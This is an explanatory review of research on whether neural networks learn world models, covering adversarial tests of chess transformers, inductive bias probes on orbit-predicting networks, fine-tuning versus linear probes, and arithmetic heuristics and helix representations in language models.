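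This standard is weaker than the one Vafa and colleagues used for the taxi models. A sound predictor may ignore most legal moves, as a strong chess player does, provided it never chooses an illegal one. Balogh and Jelasity prefer this standard partly because, even for simple languages, a model cannot learn exactly the right set of sequences from examples alone, but it can in principle learn to produce only valid ones. Their method also avoids the probability threshold that complicated the taxi results.

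The adversary plays White and always moves legally, and the network replies as Black. The strongest attack looks one move ahead. After a game *s*, it considers every legal move *a* and finds the illegal reply *b* to which the network gives the highest probability. It then plays

*a*\* = the legal *a* that maximises max *m*(*b* | *s*, *a*), taken over illegal replies *b*.

If the most probable illegal reply has a probability of 1% after one white move and 30% after another, the adversary plays the second, even if that move loses a queen. The attack succeeds when the network's most probable reply is illegal.

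Balogh and Jelasity compared this attack with four alternatives. The first plays the legal move that causes the largest error in a board probe. The second plays the move to which the network assigns the lowest probability, as in the adversarial taxi detours. The third plays random legal moves, and the fourth plays the network's top-ranked moves, corrected where they are illegal.

The study covered 24 networks of 86 million parameters each, trained on six sets of games with four training recipes. On ordinary test games, the networks with the largest training sets made legal moves 99.75% to 99.98% of the time. However, none of the 24 followed the rules in every position, and the strongest attack got most of them to make an illegal move in nearly every game.

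The table shows how often each attack succeeded against two networks trained to predict the next token. Games began with 10 moves from the network's own training set, except in the last two columns, where they began with random legal moves. The values marked "about" follow from the differences that Balogh and Jelasity report.

| Adversary's move | 10 million random games | 16 million human games | Human games, 20 random moves first | Human games, 60 random moves first |
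|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invites an illegal reply | 97.2% | about 39% | 66.7% | 86.4% |
| Random | 67.3% | 10.7% | 24.4% | 49.5% |
| Least likely | 51.6% | about 7% | 16.5% | 37.4% |
| Confuses the board probe | 54.1% | about 6% | 8.0% | 24.5% |
| Network's own choice | 17.2% | 28.7% | 20.3% | 35.1% |

The network trained on human games made legal moves 99.85% of the time on test games. If errors were independent, a player with that error rate would make an illegal move in about 5% of games of average length. The strongest attack succeeded in about 39% of games from familiar openings and 86.4% of games after 60 random moves. Balogh and Jelasity think this network appears sound because it steers games back towards familiar positions. The least-likely-move attack did no better than random play against either network, so a network's score on adversarial detours is weak evidence of its worst-case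 performance.

An attack succeeds if the network predicts either an illegal move or the end of the game too early. About 70% of the human training games end early, mostly because a player resigns, agrees to a draw or runs out of time, so a network that predicts a resignation in a lost position may be right about human players. False endings account for about three-quarters of the failures when the network trained on human games faces its own preferred moves. Balogh and Jelasity report that illegal moves dominate for the other attacks on that network, so resignations can't account for the main result.

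### How data and training change the result

More training data consistently helped. When tested with random moves, the standard network failed in 95.4% of games after training on 500,000 random games, 85.4% after two million and 67.3% after ten million.

Networks trained on human games were sounder than those trained on random games, although random data gave better results for taxis and Othello. The results probably differ because the studies used different standards. Vafa and colleagues' tests penalise a network for ruling out legal but foolish moves, which are rare in human games, but a network can rule out these moves and still be sound. The networks trained on random games did better when Balogh and Jelasity compared the moves each network treated as possible with the full set of legal moves.

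One of the alternative recipes trained the network to give equal probability to all legal moves. Its effect is hard to see in the attack success rates because it also made games longer. When the attacker moved at random, the success rate against networks trained on human games rose from 10.7% to 91.4%, but the average game also grew from about 50 moves to 132. A network that imitates people usually beats a random opponent quickly and has little time to make a mistake, while one that treats all legal moves as equal keeps playing without trying to win. Against the strongest attack, networks trained on ten million random games lasted 81 moves on average with the new recipe and 52 without it. So the recipe seems to teach the rules better while making the network worse at ending games.

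In the long games, many of the networks also became suddenly unreliable after 150 moves, and no training game had been longer than that. Apart from a few rules about draws, the legality of a chess move doesn't depend on how long the game has lasted, so a network that computed legal moves only from its record of the board should not fail at a particular move number. The taxi network's localization failures on long rides had a similar trigger.

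### Does the network use the board that a probe finds?

Another recipe trained the network to predict the board state as well as the next token. With large training sets, the resulting probes were almost perfectly accurate, but soundness hardly improved. Attacks that caused errors in the board probe were also weak at forcing illegal moves. When such an attack forced an illegal move from the usual network trained on human games, the move would have been legal on the probe's board only 19% of the time. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the board a probe extracts has little causal role in most of their networks.

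This result and Karvonen's successful edits come from different layers, so they may not conflict. Balogh and Jelasity attached their probes to the last layer, where a network has little left to do except output its move. Karvonen mostly edited earlier layers. In his 8-layer network, editing only the fifth layer made 85.5% of moves legal on the altered board, while editing only the eighth gave 42.5%, about the same as with no edit (41.0%). The network seems to use its internal board in the middle layers and then carry an unused copy to the end. The failed attacks on the probe are good evidence about that copy, but they don't show that the network chose its move without a board.

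### Seeing the board and keeping track of it

A network that reads only moves can choose an illegal one because it represents the board incorrectly or because it misapplies a rule to a correctly represented board. Balogh and Jelasity sorted the illegal moves that their attacks produced and found that attempts to move a blocked or pinned piece were among the most common. Either error could cause such a move. An attempt to move a piece from an empty square is a clearer sign that the network represents the board incorrectly.

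In *Chess-World-Model*, Walker and Lyons (2026) trained networks on ten million human games to output the complete position after every move, including details such as castling rights and the move count. This tests position tracking alone, because the networks don't predict players' moves and so have no weak play to imitate. The four largest networks got the entire position right 99.95% to 99.99% of the time in new human games, and 96.6% to 99.0% of the time in random games of the same lengths.

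Random games at their natural, longer lengths were much harder. The best network got about 80% of positions right, and one that had scored 98.7% on the shortened games fell to 61.2%. Some of these errors may be trivial, because a position is marked wrong even if only its move count is wrong. But networks clearly can lose track of a board even when they are trained only to track it.

Small recurrent networks, which update a running summary after each move, tracked the board much better than a small transformer. A transformer has only a fixed number of layers in which to reconstruct the position, a limit that Othello-GPT also faces. In human games, the gap between the two types almost disappeared when the networks were larger.

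Mészáros and colleagues instead gave their network the board position as input, so it didn't have to track the pieces, but it still chose illegal moves on nearly 10% of the boards with many knights. Those errors can't come from losing track of the position, so the rules the network learned must be imperfect on such boards. The network did much better elsewhere, which suggests that tracking causes a good share of the errors in networks that read only moves. The comparison is loose, however, because the networks also differ in size and training data.

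The tests also differ in severity. None of these studies searched for positions where the network that sees the board makes illegal moves, so its scores are averages over positions that the researchers happened to choose. Even with a good average, a network can make many errors over a long game. At 99.36% legality per move, as in Chess960, it would get through 40 moves without an error in about 77% of games if errors were independent. In Horde, the figure would be about 19%.

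A worst-case test shows that a failure exists but not how often players would encounter it. The strongest attack requires the network's probabilities for every possible reply and takes 10 to 20 times as much computation as the simpler ones. Few casual opponents would find these sequences by chance, but an opponent could find them by searching. Researchers have found similar weaknesses in strong Go programs this way.

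## Does a model that predicts orbits learn the law of gravity?

Othello and chess each have one set of rules, so researchers know which model of the game to look for inside a network. The motion of planets has two famous descriptions. In the 17th century, the astronomer Johannes Kepler found that each planet follows an ellipse with the Sun at one focus, which is enough to predict its position very well. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between the planet and the Sun,

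*F* = *G* *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²,

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. Newton's law also covers problems that Kepler's ellipses do not, such as the tides.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a transformer that predicts planets' positions has learned Newton's laws, which explain the orbits, or only patterns like Kepler's, which describe them. They concluded that the network had not learned Newton's mechanics and behaved as if it relied on heuristics specific to each task. Two papers from February 2026 dispute parts of that conclusion.

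### What a learner does with a few examples

The taxi tests examined a network's outputs on its original task, while the newer test examines how the network learns another task from a small amount of data. A few examples never determine a rule. A learner that has seen only 2 → 4 might double the number, square it or add two, and its answer for 3 (6, 9 or 5) shows which rule it chose. The kind of rule a learner tends to choose is its *inductive bias*. Every learner needs one because, by the no-free-lunch theorem, no learner would do better than any other on average if all rules were equally likely.

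Vafa and colleagues argue that a network that has learned a world model should favour rules that depend only on the state of that world. Their *inductive bias probe* doesn't read a network's activations, as an ordinary probe does. It retrains the network, in four steps:

- Invent a task whose answer depends only on the state, for example by giving each intersection in a town a random label, 0 or 1.
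- Fine-tune the network on the task, which means training it further on a small set of examples.
- Record its predictions for inputs outside that set.
- Repeat this with many invented tasks, starting from the original network each time, and compare the predictions.

The examples do not determine the labels of unseen states, so the researchers do not score accuracy. They compare predictions for pairs of inputs. Let *φ*(*x*) be the state that input *x* leads to, and *m*ᴰ(*x*) the network's prediction after fine-tuning on dataset *D*. Averaged over datasets and pairs of inputs, the two scores are

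respecting state = P[ *m*ᴰ(*x*) = *m*ᴰ(*x*′), given *φ*(*x*) = *φ*(*x*′) ]

distinguishing state = 1 − P[ *m*ᴰ(*x*) = *m*ᴰ(*x*′), given *φ*(*x*) ≠ *φ*(*x*′) ]

These are the counterparts of compression and distinction in the taxi study.

Four short rides start at A1 in the nine-intersection town. "East, north" and "north, east" both end at B2, "east, east" ends at C1, and "north, north" ends at A3. One learner predicts a label for each intersection. Another uses only the last move, predicting one label for rides that end with east and one for rides that end with north. Suppose each label is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

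The last-move learner gives the two rides to B2 the same label only half the time. Five pairs of rides end at different intersections. Two of those pairs have the same last move, so the learner's predictions for them always agree. Its predictions for the other three pairs agree half the time. The average agreement is (2 × 1 + 3 × 0.5) / 5 = 0.7, so its score for distinguishing state is 0.3.

| Learner | Respecting state | Distinguishing state | Rescaled |
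|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the intersection | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1 and 1 |
| Uses the last move | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 and 0.6 |
| Always predicts 1 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1 and 0 |
| Guesses at random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 and 1 |

Even the ideal learner has a raw score of only 0.5 for distinguishing states, because two intersections with random labels share a label half the time. Vafa and colleagues therefore rescale their scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. As in the taxi study, the two scores have to be read together, because a learner can get a perfect score for distinguishing states by guessing.

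### Accurate orbits, poor forces

The researchers simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one star and up to 10 planets, and recorded the positions at intervals of a week or six months. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, so every position became two tokens, and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next token. The input contained no masses, speeds or forces.

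The network predicts orbits in new solar systems with an *R*² above 0.9999. Even 100 steps ahead, its mean squared error is about a thousandth that of a baseline that always predicts the planet's current position.

To apply the inductive bias probe, the researchers fine-tuned the transformer on 100 small datasets, each with 100 examples, where the answer was a simple function of the planet's position, velocity and mass and the star's mass. They compared its predictions with those of an "oracle", a simple learner given these quantities directly. If the transformer extrapolated from the same state, it should make similar predictions for orbits whenever the oracle does. Instead, it often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

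The researchers then fine-tuned the network to predict forces. They gave it 1% of the true force vectors for the planets of our solar system and had it predict the rest. Its predictions were poor, although an oracle that copied forces from the two most similar labelled states did well with the same amount of data.

In a larger test, the network learned to predict the strength of the force from 9,000 simulated systems. The researchers applied *symbolic regression* to its predictions, which means that a program searched for a short formula that fits them. They did this for five samples, which they call galaxies:

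| Sample | Formula that fits the network's predictions |
|---|---|
| Galaxy 1 | (sin(1 / sin(*r* − 0.24)) + 1.45) × 1 / (1/*r* + *m*₂) |
| Galaxy 2 | cos(cos(2.19 *m*₁)) |
| Galaxy 3 | cos(sin(0.48 / *m*₁)) |
| Galaxy 4 | sin(*r* + 8569.2 + 1/*m*₁) |
| Galaxy 5 | cos(cos(exp(*m*₂))) |

The same search applied to the oracle's predictions found Newton's law all five times.

The network's predictions clearly don't follow Newton's law, but the five formulas don't establish Vafa and colleagues' interpretation that it constructs a different law for each sample. The five galaxies are random draws from the same test set, and a single fine-tuned network made all the predictions. It's more likely that no short formula fits those predictions, so the search returns a different bad fit each time. If *m*₁ is the planet's mass, the formula for Galaxy 2 is practically a constant, because the simulated planets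 have at most a thousandth of the Sun's mass.

The oracle also has an advantage in the larger test. The force on a planet is proportional to the planet's mass, but the network can't infer that mass from the positions because it has almost no effect on the orbit. The researchers partly compensated by adding two labelled points from each test system to the training data. The hidden masses can't explain the whole failure, though. The researchers also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose movements do reveal both masses. That network had a similarly poor inductive bias, and the search returned a force proportional to *m*₁/*e*ʳ.

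### Language models with ten known forces

Large language models learn from text that states Newton's law many times. Vafa and colleagues ran a small test of three such models from 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They could not fine-tune these models, so they put the examples in the prompt. For each of five solar systems, the prompt listed 450 positions of a planet and gave the force at 10 of them. The model had to predict the remaining forces, but the prompt did not label the numbers as forces.

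A solver who thought of Newton's law would need only one labelled point to calculate the force at the other positions. The star is at the origin and the masses stay the same within a system, so the force times the squared distance must be constant. In the paper's example, the planet is at (−26.06, −7.01) when the force is 2.908 × 10⁻⁵. The squared distance is 728.3, which gives a constant of about 0.0212. The last position in the list is (−20.28, −15.66), where the squared distance is 656.5, so the force there is about 3.23 × 10⁻⁵.

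Most of the models' predictions were poor. The formulas fitted to these predictions were simpler than those for the orbit network, but the experiments differ too much to compare directly. The models may have failed for several reasons, since each had to recognise an unlabelled quantity and then write out hundreds of calculations in one answer. The test covered five solar systems and used models that newer ones have since replaced, so it is weak evidence about language models in general.

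### Lattices and Othello

Vafa and colleagues also applied the probe to two worlds with separate states, a lattice and Othello. In the lattice, a walker steps left, steps right or stays put on a line of up to five positions. They trained five kinds of network on each world, including two recurrent networks (the RNN and LSTM) and two more recent designs that work in a similar way (Mamba and Mamba-2). All five always chose a legal move on the lattice and did so at least 99.2% of the time in Othello.

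Each pair of numbers in the table gives the score for respecting state, then the score for distinguishing it. The untrained networks had random weights before fine-tuning.

| Network | Lattice with five positions | Othello | Othello, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.57, 0.80 | 0.63, 0.80 | 0.23, 0.99 |
| LSTM | 0.78, 0.92 | 0.56, 0.61 | 0.44, 0.68 |
| Transformer | 0.48, 0.68 | 0.70, 0.62 | 0.71, 0.84 |
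| Mamba | 0.57, 0.87 | 0.68, 0.73 | 0.30, 0.93 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.62, 0.86 | 0.65, 0.69 | 0.47, 0.90 |

Scores on the lattice were high with only two positions and fell as the researchers added more. The transformer did worst there.

The researchers then considered what the networks might be using instead of the state. One possibility is the set of legal next moves. The three middle positions on the five-position lattice allow the same moves, and many different Othello boards also share the same legal moves. If a network sorts states by their legal moves, it should be worse at distinguishing two states that share them. All five networks were worse at this, both on the lattice and in Othello. The transformer's score for distinguishing Othello boards was 0.46 when the legal moves were the same and 0.63 when they differed.

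Another experiment points the same way. The researchers fine-tuned networks to output the whole Othello board. The predicted boards often contained errors, but even the wrong ones frequently allowed exactly the same moves as the true board. (The taxi network groups intersections in a similar way, which helps it avoid illegal moves when it confuses two of them.)

These findings are compatible with the evidence that Othello-GPT represents nearly every square correctly and uses that information to choose moves. A network may use its representation of the board for one task without relying on it when it learns a new one.

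The random labels may also make the test unfair to a network that represents the board well. Such a network will have nearly the same internal representation for two boards that differ by one disc, so it will tend to predict the same label for both, which lowers its score for distinguishing states. The Othello inputs make this problem worse. They come from 210 ten-move openings that all lead to the same board, so many of the positions along the way are very similar. An untrained network has no representation of the board to generalise from. All five networks distinguished Othello boards better before they were trained on the game, which would be strange if the score measured knowledge of the board.

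### Do the scores predict useful learning?

Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned the Othello networks on three meaningful tasks, such as deciding which player has more discs. Prior training on the game helped every network on every task. On the disc task, the pretrained transformer's accuracy was 95.6%, compared with 75.4% for one that started from random weights. Yet on the inductive bias probe, the untrained transformer had scored about the same as the pretrained one for respecting state and much better for distinguishing it.

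The researchers report that networks with better inductive bias scores did better on these tasks. They divide the score for respecting state by one minus the score for distinguishing it, and give correlations between this ratio and performance of 0.46 to 0.97, but they leave out the signs. Recalculating the correlations with accuracy from the paper's own tables, across all ten networks, gives about −0.5, −0.65 and −0.96, so networks with higher ratios tended to do worse. The untrained RNN has by far the highest ratio, about 23, because its near-random predictions score 0.99 for distinguishing states. Without this network, the correlations are still negative, between about −0.4 and −0.6.

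The probe is therefore better evidence about how a network handles arbitrary new labels than about whether it has a usable model of the board.

### A poor sense of distance

To compute Newton's gravitational force, a network needs the distance between two positions. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue that the way Vafa and colleagues prepared the data made distances hard to learn.

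The 7,000 bins cover 100 astronomical units (AU, the distance from the Earth to the Sun), so each bin is about two million kilometres wide. The network starts with a random vector for each bin, and nothing in those vectors indicates that bin 3,500 is next to bin 3,501. The network has to learn the order of the bins from examples.

Liu and colleagues tested how well the released network had done this by fitting a linear formula that predicts each bin's coordinate from its vector. The fit had an *R*² of about 0.86 for both coordinates. For bins spread evenly over 100 AU, that still leaves a typical error of about 11 AU, more than the distance from the Sun to Saturn. When they passed the points of a circular orbit through the formula, the circle turned into four blurred clouds.

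They studied the problem further with small transformers trained on waves in one dimension. For a vocabulary of *V* bins and *D* training tokens, the error in the learned map followed

1 − *R*² ≈ 0.52 × *V*^1.33 / *D*^1.15.

With ten times as many bins, a network would need about 14 times as much data to learn an equally good map. The formula behind this estimate comes from vocabularies of 64 to 1,024 bins. At 7,000 bins, gains from extra data slowed, so more data might not have been enough to repair the original network. Larger vectors hardly helped beyond about eight dimensions. Using fewer bins improved the map much more than extra data or larger vectors did, but it also makes each position less precise.

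The network could have a better map elsewhere, even though the one in its token vectors is poor. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it might store positions in a nonlinear form, and their formula used only the vectors at the network's input. The network could hardly predict orbits so accurately if it couldn't distinguish positions 11 AU apart, so its later layers must recover much of the missing detail in some form.

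### Continuous coordinates and noisy training

The simplest way to preserve distances is to give the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found that bins worked better. Liu and colleagues traced the poorer results with ordinary numbers to errors that build up as the network generates an orbit. Each predicted position becomes part of the next input, so a small error leads to a larger one, until the planet falls into the star or flies off. Bins limit this buildup by rounding every prediction to one of a fixed set of values.

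Liu and colleagues solved the problem by adding random noise to the past positions during training while requiring the network to predict the true next position. The network learned to continue an orbit from slightly wrong inputs. A moderate amount of noise worked best. When networks had to generate 50 positions after seeing 50, the best networks trained with noise on continuous coordinates beat the best ones with bins at every training size. Without noise, networks with continuous coordinates could lose to those with bins when there was a lot of training data.

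These networks had an easier task than the one in the original study, because each orbit contained a single planet, the time step was fixed and the star's pull never varied.

### Ellipses with a long memory, forces with a short one

Accurate networks with continuous coordinates still didn't represent Newton's forces precisely. Liu and colleagues used linear probes to look for another model inside them, testing for the lengths of an ellipse's axes and for a vector that gives its orientation and how stretched it is. They then varied the *context length*, the number of past positions the network can use.

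| Context length | *R*² for the ellipse | *R*² for the force |
|---|---|---|
| 100 positions | about 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| 2 positions | about 0.9 | about 0.999 |

With 100 positions, a network can fit an ellipse to the past orbit and continue the curve. With two, it has too little of the orbit to fit a curve in this way, but it can still predict the next position from the local motion. Newton's mechanics gives

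next position ≈ 2 × current − previous + acceleration × (time step)².

In Liu and colleagues' units, a planet at distance 1 from the star has an acceleration of 1 towards it, and the time step is 0.2. Suppose a planet in a circular orbit moves from (0.980, −0.199) to (1, 0) in one step. Without gravity, its next position would be (1.020, 0.199). The star's pull changes the first coordinate by −1 × 0.2² = −0.04, so the planet moves to (0.980, 0.199) instead, which is on the circle.

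The change from one model to the other was gradual as the context length varied. Networks with longer contexts also predicted orbits more accurately, probably because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise than a force calculated from two. Training for accuracy therefore does little to favor Newton's model when a long history is available.

A context of two positions works only because the star's pull is the same in all of Liu and colleagues' orbits. It would not work on Vafa and colleagues' data, where the stars' masses range from 0.5 to 5 times the Sun's. A network would need at least three positions there to measure the acceleration and estimate the star's mass from it.

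The claim that these networks compute forces or ellipses rests on probes, and no interventions tested whether the networks use what the probes found. The formula above also implies that each component of the force is nearly a weighted sum of the two input positions and the predicted one, so a linear probe might find the components in any network that predicts well from two positions. The strength of the force isn't a weighted sum of these positions, but the probe found it just as precisely, which makes the result more convincing.

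### An ellipse is a coherent model too

A network that works out a planet's elliptical orbit and its position along it has a coherent model of the motion rather than a bundle of heuristics. It gives each orbit one consistent description, and Kepler's laws then determine the planet's speed and therefore its next position. The network might still do poorly on a test for Newtonian forces, so failing to find the expected model doesn't prove that a network has no coherent model.

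The two descriptions contain much the same information. If the star's pull is known, a planet's position and velocity determine its ellipse and where it is on that ellipse, and vice versa. But the conversion is nonlinear, so a simple function of position and velocity may be hard for a network that stores ellipses to learn from 100 examples, as the inductive bias probe required.

The choice of model still matters in unfamiliar situations. If a passing star knocked a planet off its course, the planet's earlier positions would describe an ellipse it no longer followed. A network that calculates forces could continue correctly from the new position and speed once the star had gone, though it would need a way to include the star's pull before then. Liu and colleagues expect Newtonian models to generalise better for this kind of reason, but they did not test this.

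Nobody has shown that Vafa and colleagues' original network is Keplerian. Liu and colleagues trained new networks on simpler data, so their results don't establish what the original network learned, but they do undermine the inference that a network relies on heuristics if it fails the Newton test.

### When fine-tuning misses what a network represents

The inductive bias probe also assumes that a network will use what it has learned when it is fine-tuned. In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) repeated the orbit experiment to test this. They trained a transformer of the same size on orbits, then either fine-tuned it to predict forces or left it unchanged and fitted a linear probe to its activations. They evaluated both methods on 50 sets of orbits with conditions outside the training range.

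| Method | Correlation with the true force | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the raw positions | 0.45 | 65% |
| Linear probe on the unchanged network | 0.91 | 25% |
| Fine-tuning the last layer only | 0.65 | 45% |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 0.05 | 82% |

The unchanged network therefore contained a good deal of information about force that fine-tuning did not use. For Jupiter, the fine-tuned network's predictions had a correlation of about −0.9 with the true force, so they generally fell when the true force rose.

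Internò and colleagues blame the narrow data used for fine-tuning, where every star has the same mass. Fine-tuning changed the deeper layers most. In the neurons that changed most, the best correlation with the planet's speed and with its distance from the star fell by about 0.15, while the correlation with mass stayed the same. They say fine-tuning erased the physics, but a drop of 0.15 suggests that the network kept much of the information and no longer used it.

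The comparison is not entirely fair to fine-tuning, because the linear probe had 10,000 training examples from varied solar systems and the fine-tuned network had much narrower data. But this objection applies mainly to Vafa and colleagues' test on our solar system, which has only one star. Their larger test used stars of many masses, and the fine-tuned network still failed to follow Newton's law.

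The probe's success does not show that the network had learned Newton's law either. When Internò and colleagues applied symbolic regression to the probe's output, the best formula was 0.1/*r*² plus a complicated term that depends on the distance and the star's mass. Newton's law multiplies 1/*r*² by both masses, but the recovered 1/*r*² term contains neither. A correlation of 0.91 also corresponds to an *R*² of about 0.83, no better than the partial trace of force that Liu and colleagues found in their Keplerian networks. The original network may well be similar, organised around something other than force, with force only partly readable from it.

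Fine-tuning can also make a network seem to have learned more in training than it did. Internò and colleagues tested networks that had been trained to simulate a supernova but predicted the explosion badly. A linear probe on these networks estimated the gas's internal energy poorly, with an average error of about 140%. After fine-tuning, the error was 18%, so the networks must have learned most of this information during the fine-tuning that was meant to test them.

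Whatever its cause, the failure after fine-tuning matters to anyone who wants to adapt a network to a new problem. MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* reports that researchers already use predictive models of this kind to study untested drugs and how unknown proteins fold. Vafa told MIT that even for basic mechanics, "there seems to be a long way to go". The 2026 results suggest that part of the difficulty comes from how these networks are adapted, and that a simple readout from an unchanged network can sometimes recover knowledge that fine-tuning leaves unused.

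## Do large language models also reason by heuristics?

The networks for taxis, board games and orbits each learned from data about one small domain. A general language model learns from text about almost everything, and nobody has a complete description of all that to compare the model with. Researchers therefore test language models on narrow tasks with exact rules. Arithmetic works well because they can check every answer and then look inside the network for the method that produced it.

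### How a language model computes 226 − 68

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four open models answer short arithmetic problems without writing out intermediate steps. The models were GPT-J (2021), Pythia-6.9B (2023) and the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 (2024). Most of the detailed results come from the smaller Llama, which treats each whole number below 1,000 as a single token, so "226 − 68 =" is four tokens and the answer, 158, is one.

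To find which parts of the model were involved in the calculation, the researchers ran it on 226 − 68 but replaced one part's output with its output for a different problem, such as 21 + 17. If the swap made 158 less likely or 38 more likely, that part was involved. They repeated this for every attention head and every layer of neurons, using 100 problems for each of the four operations.

The parts of the network that matter for the calculation form a *circuit*. A few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operation to the last position, and neurons in the second half of the network turn them into an answer. A linear probe could read the answer accurately only at the last position, and only from layer 16 of 32 onwards.

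The researchers then replaced the activity of everything outside the circuit with its average over all sums. They use *faithfulness* to mean the share of the model's performance that survives this change, where 1 is the intact model and 0 is a model with every part averaged. The circuit scored 0.96. The measure compares the right answer's score with the highest score of any answer, so a right answer that came a close second would still do well. A faithfulness of 0.96 therefore doesn't mean that the circuit got 96% of sums right.

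### Many small votes for one answer

High faithfulness requires only about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of the later layers, or 3,200 neurons for each operation. Each neuron responds to certain pairs of numbers, and many directly raise the scores of certain answers. For example, one neuron in layer 24 is strongly active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of answers in that range. Other neurons respond to just one of the two numbers, such as when the first is even, and often supply information to later layers instead of directly raising an answer's score.

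A simplified version with three rules shows how such votes can add up to 158:

| Candidate | Between 150 and 180 | Ends in 8 | Remainder 2 when divided by 3 | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 148 | no | yes | no | 1 |
| 155 | yes | no | yes | 2 |
| 158 | yes | yes | yes | 3 |
| 168 | yes | yes | no | 2 |
| 188 | no | yes | yes | 2 |

None of the three rules has to compute 158. The last digit depends only on the 6 and the 8, the remainder depends only on the remainders of 226 and 68, and a rough estimate (230 − 70) gives the range. In the real model, far more neurons contribute, with different strengths.

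Nikankin and colleagues classed 91% of the top neurons as heuristics of this kind. Their program listed the sums that a rule covers, took an equally long list of the sums that activated the neuron most, and counted a match if the lists overlapped by at least 60%. This threshold is demanding for narrow rules, but a rule such as "the first number is even" covers half of all sums, so even a neuron unrelated to the rule would overlap by about 50%. The 91% may therefore include some neurons that match a rule only loosely.

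Switching neurons off gives better evidence. When the researchers disabled all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on sums covered by that rule fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and it fell less on other sums. The model still got most of the covered sums right, which makes sense if many rules support each answer. Disabling neurons from several of the rules that apply to a sum lowered accuracy much more than disabling the same number of neurons from rules that don't apply.

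In saved copies of Pythia-6.9B from different stages of training, the final set of heuristic neurons built up gradually. Disabling 25 of the relevant neurons in each layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage tested, so these rules did not replace some earlier method.

### Why some sums come out wrong

The smaller Llama gets 96% of subtractions right but only 84% of multiplications, with numbers up to 300. A model that applied the written methods correctly would have no such gap. Nikankin and colleagues considered two explanations for the errors and compared 50 problems that the model got right with 50 that it got wrong.

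A shortage of rules covering the difficult sums does not seem to explain the model's errors, because the sums it got wrong had more relevant neurons on average than the sums it got right. The other possible explanation was that the relevant neurons respond too weakly or give too little support to the right answer. Total support was lower for the sums the model got wrong, but only slightly.

That leaves much of the failure unexplained. The researchers added up the votes for the right answer but not those for wrong answers. A model answers 168 instead of 158 when the votes for 168 add up to more, however strong the votes for 158 are. Comparing the two totals for each sum the model got wrong would be a more direct test.

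### Adding by turning dials

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found a more orderly method in some of the same models. They studied how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B add numbers from 0 to 99, and first examined how the models represent a single number.

Each number *a* has a position along a line and a position on each of four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. Together these form a kind of helix:

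*a*, and cos(2π*a*/*T*) and sin(2π*a*/*T*) for *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

The circles work like clock dials. On the dial with ten marks, 27 is at 7 and 35 is at 5. Adding their angles moves the hand past the top to 2, the last digit of 62. On the dial with 100 marks, the sum is at 62, but neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart, compared with 36° on the ten-mark dial. The dials with fewer marks therefore help to separate close answers, while the line can separate 62 from 162. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the Clock algorithm, a name from earlier work on small networks.

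To check that GPT-J uses the helix, the researchers replaced its activations for one number with a helix fitted to another number. This raised the right answer's score by 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they inserted the real activations and 3.09 when they used a polynomial with the same number of terms. A helix fitted to numbers in shuffled order had no such effect.

The paper also traces how GPT-J adds two numbers. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the helices for the two numbers to the last token position. Neurons in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and neurons in layers 19 to 27 convert it into an answer.

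### Do the two accounts conflict?

The bundle of heuristics and the Clock algorithm may largely be the same calculation described at different levels. Suppose a neuron responds to the answer's position on the ten-mark dial and is most active at 8. Nikankin and colleagues would class it as a heuristic for answers that end in 8, while Kantamneni and Tegmark would call it one part of the Clock algorithm. Similarly, a neuron that is most active for a range of answers could be responding to the line and the 100-mark dial.

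A shared template for all these neurons would be evidence of an algorithm, as it would be for the pattern-detecting neurons in Othello-GPT. Kantamneni and Tegmark come close to finding one. They modelled the inputs of 4,587 important neurons in GPT-J with a single type of formula, made of straight lines and waves with the four periods. When they put the formula's values into the model and replaced all other neurons' values with their averages, the model kept roughly 75% of the performance it had with the real values. But the formula has 27 adjustable numbers for each neuron, so it describes a form the neurons share but isn't a short program that could generate them.

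The central step is also missing. The trigonometric identity

cos(*a* + *b*) = cos *a* cos *b* − sin *a* sin *b*

would produce the angle of the sum from the two separate angles, but Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate this calculation in the model. They accept that the Clock algorithm may be one of several methods working together. The helix for the sum mattered less in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other models. In GPT-J, the helix also explained integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation less well than a generic summary of the activations did.

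The evidence that models use an orderly method is good for adding small numbers but much weaker for other arithmetic. Even an orderly method may work only for a narrow range of numbers. GPT-J got 80.5% of additions right in the study of numbers below 100, but only 23% in Nikankin and colleagues' tests with numbers up to 300. Some of that gap is because the first study added instructions to the prompt. But GPT-J also seems to represent three-digit numbers differently, since the values along its main direction for size jump sharply at 100.

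All these models treat a number like 226 as one token. Models that split it into digits need extra steps to combine them and could have learned something closer to the column method taught in schools. Both papers acknowledge this limitation.

### Three people in three seats

The taxi study by Vafa and colleagues included an early test of language models based only on their outputs. They gave puzzles about three people in three seats to eight models from 2024 or earlier. When the clues determined where everyone sat, most models did well, and GPT-4 solved every puzzle.

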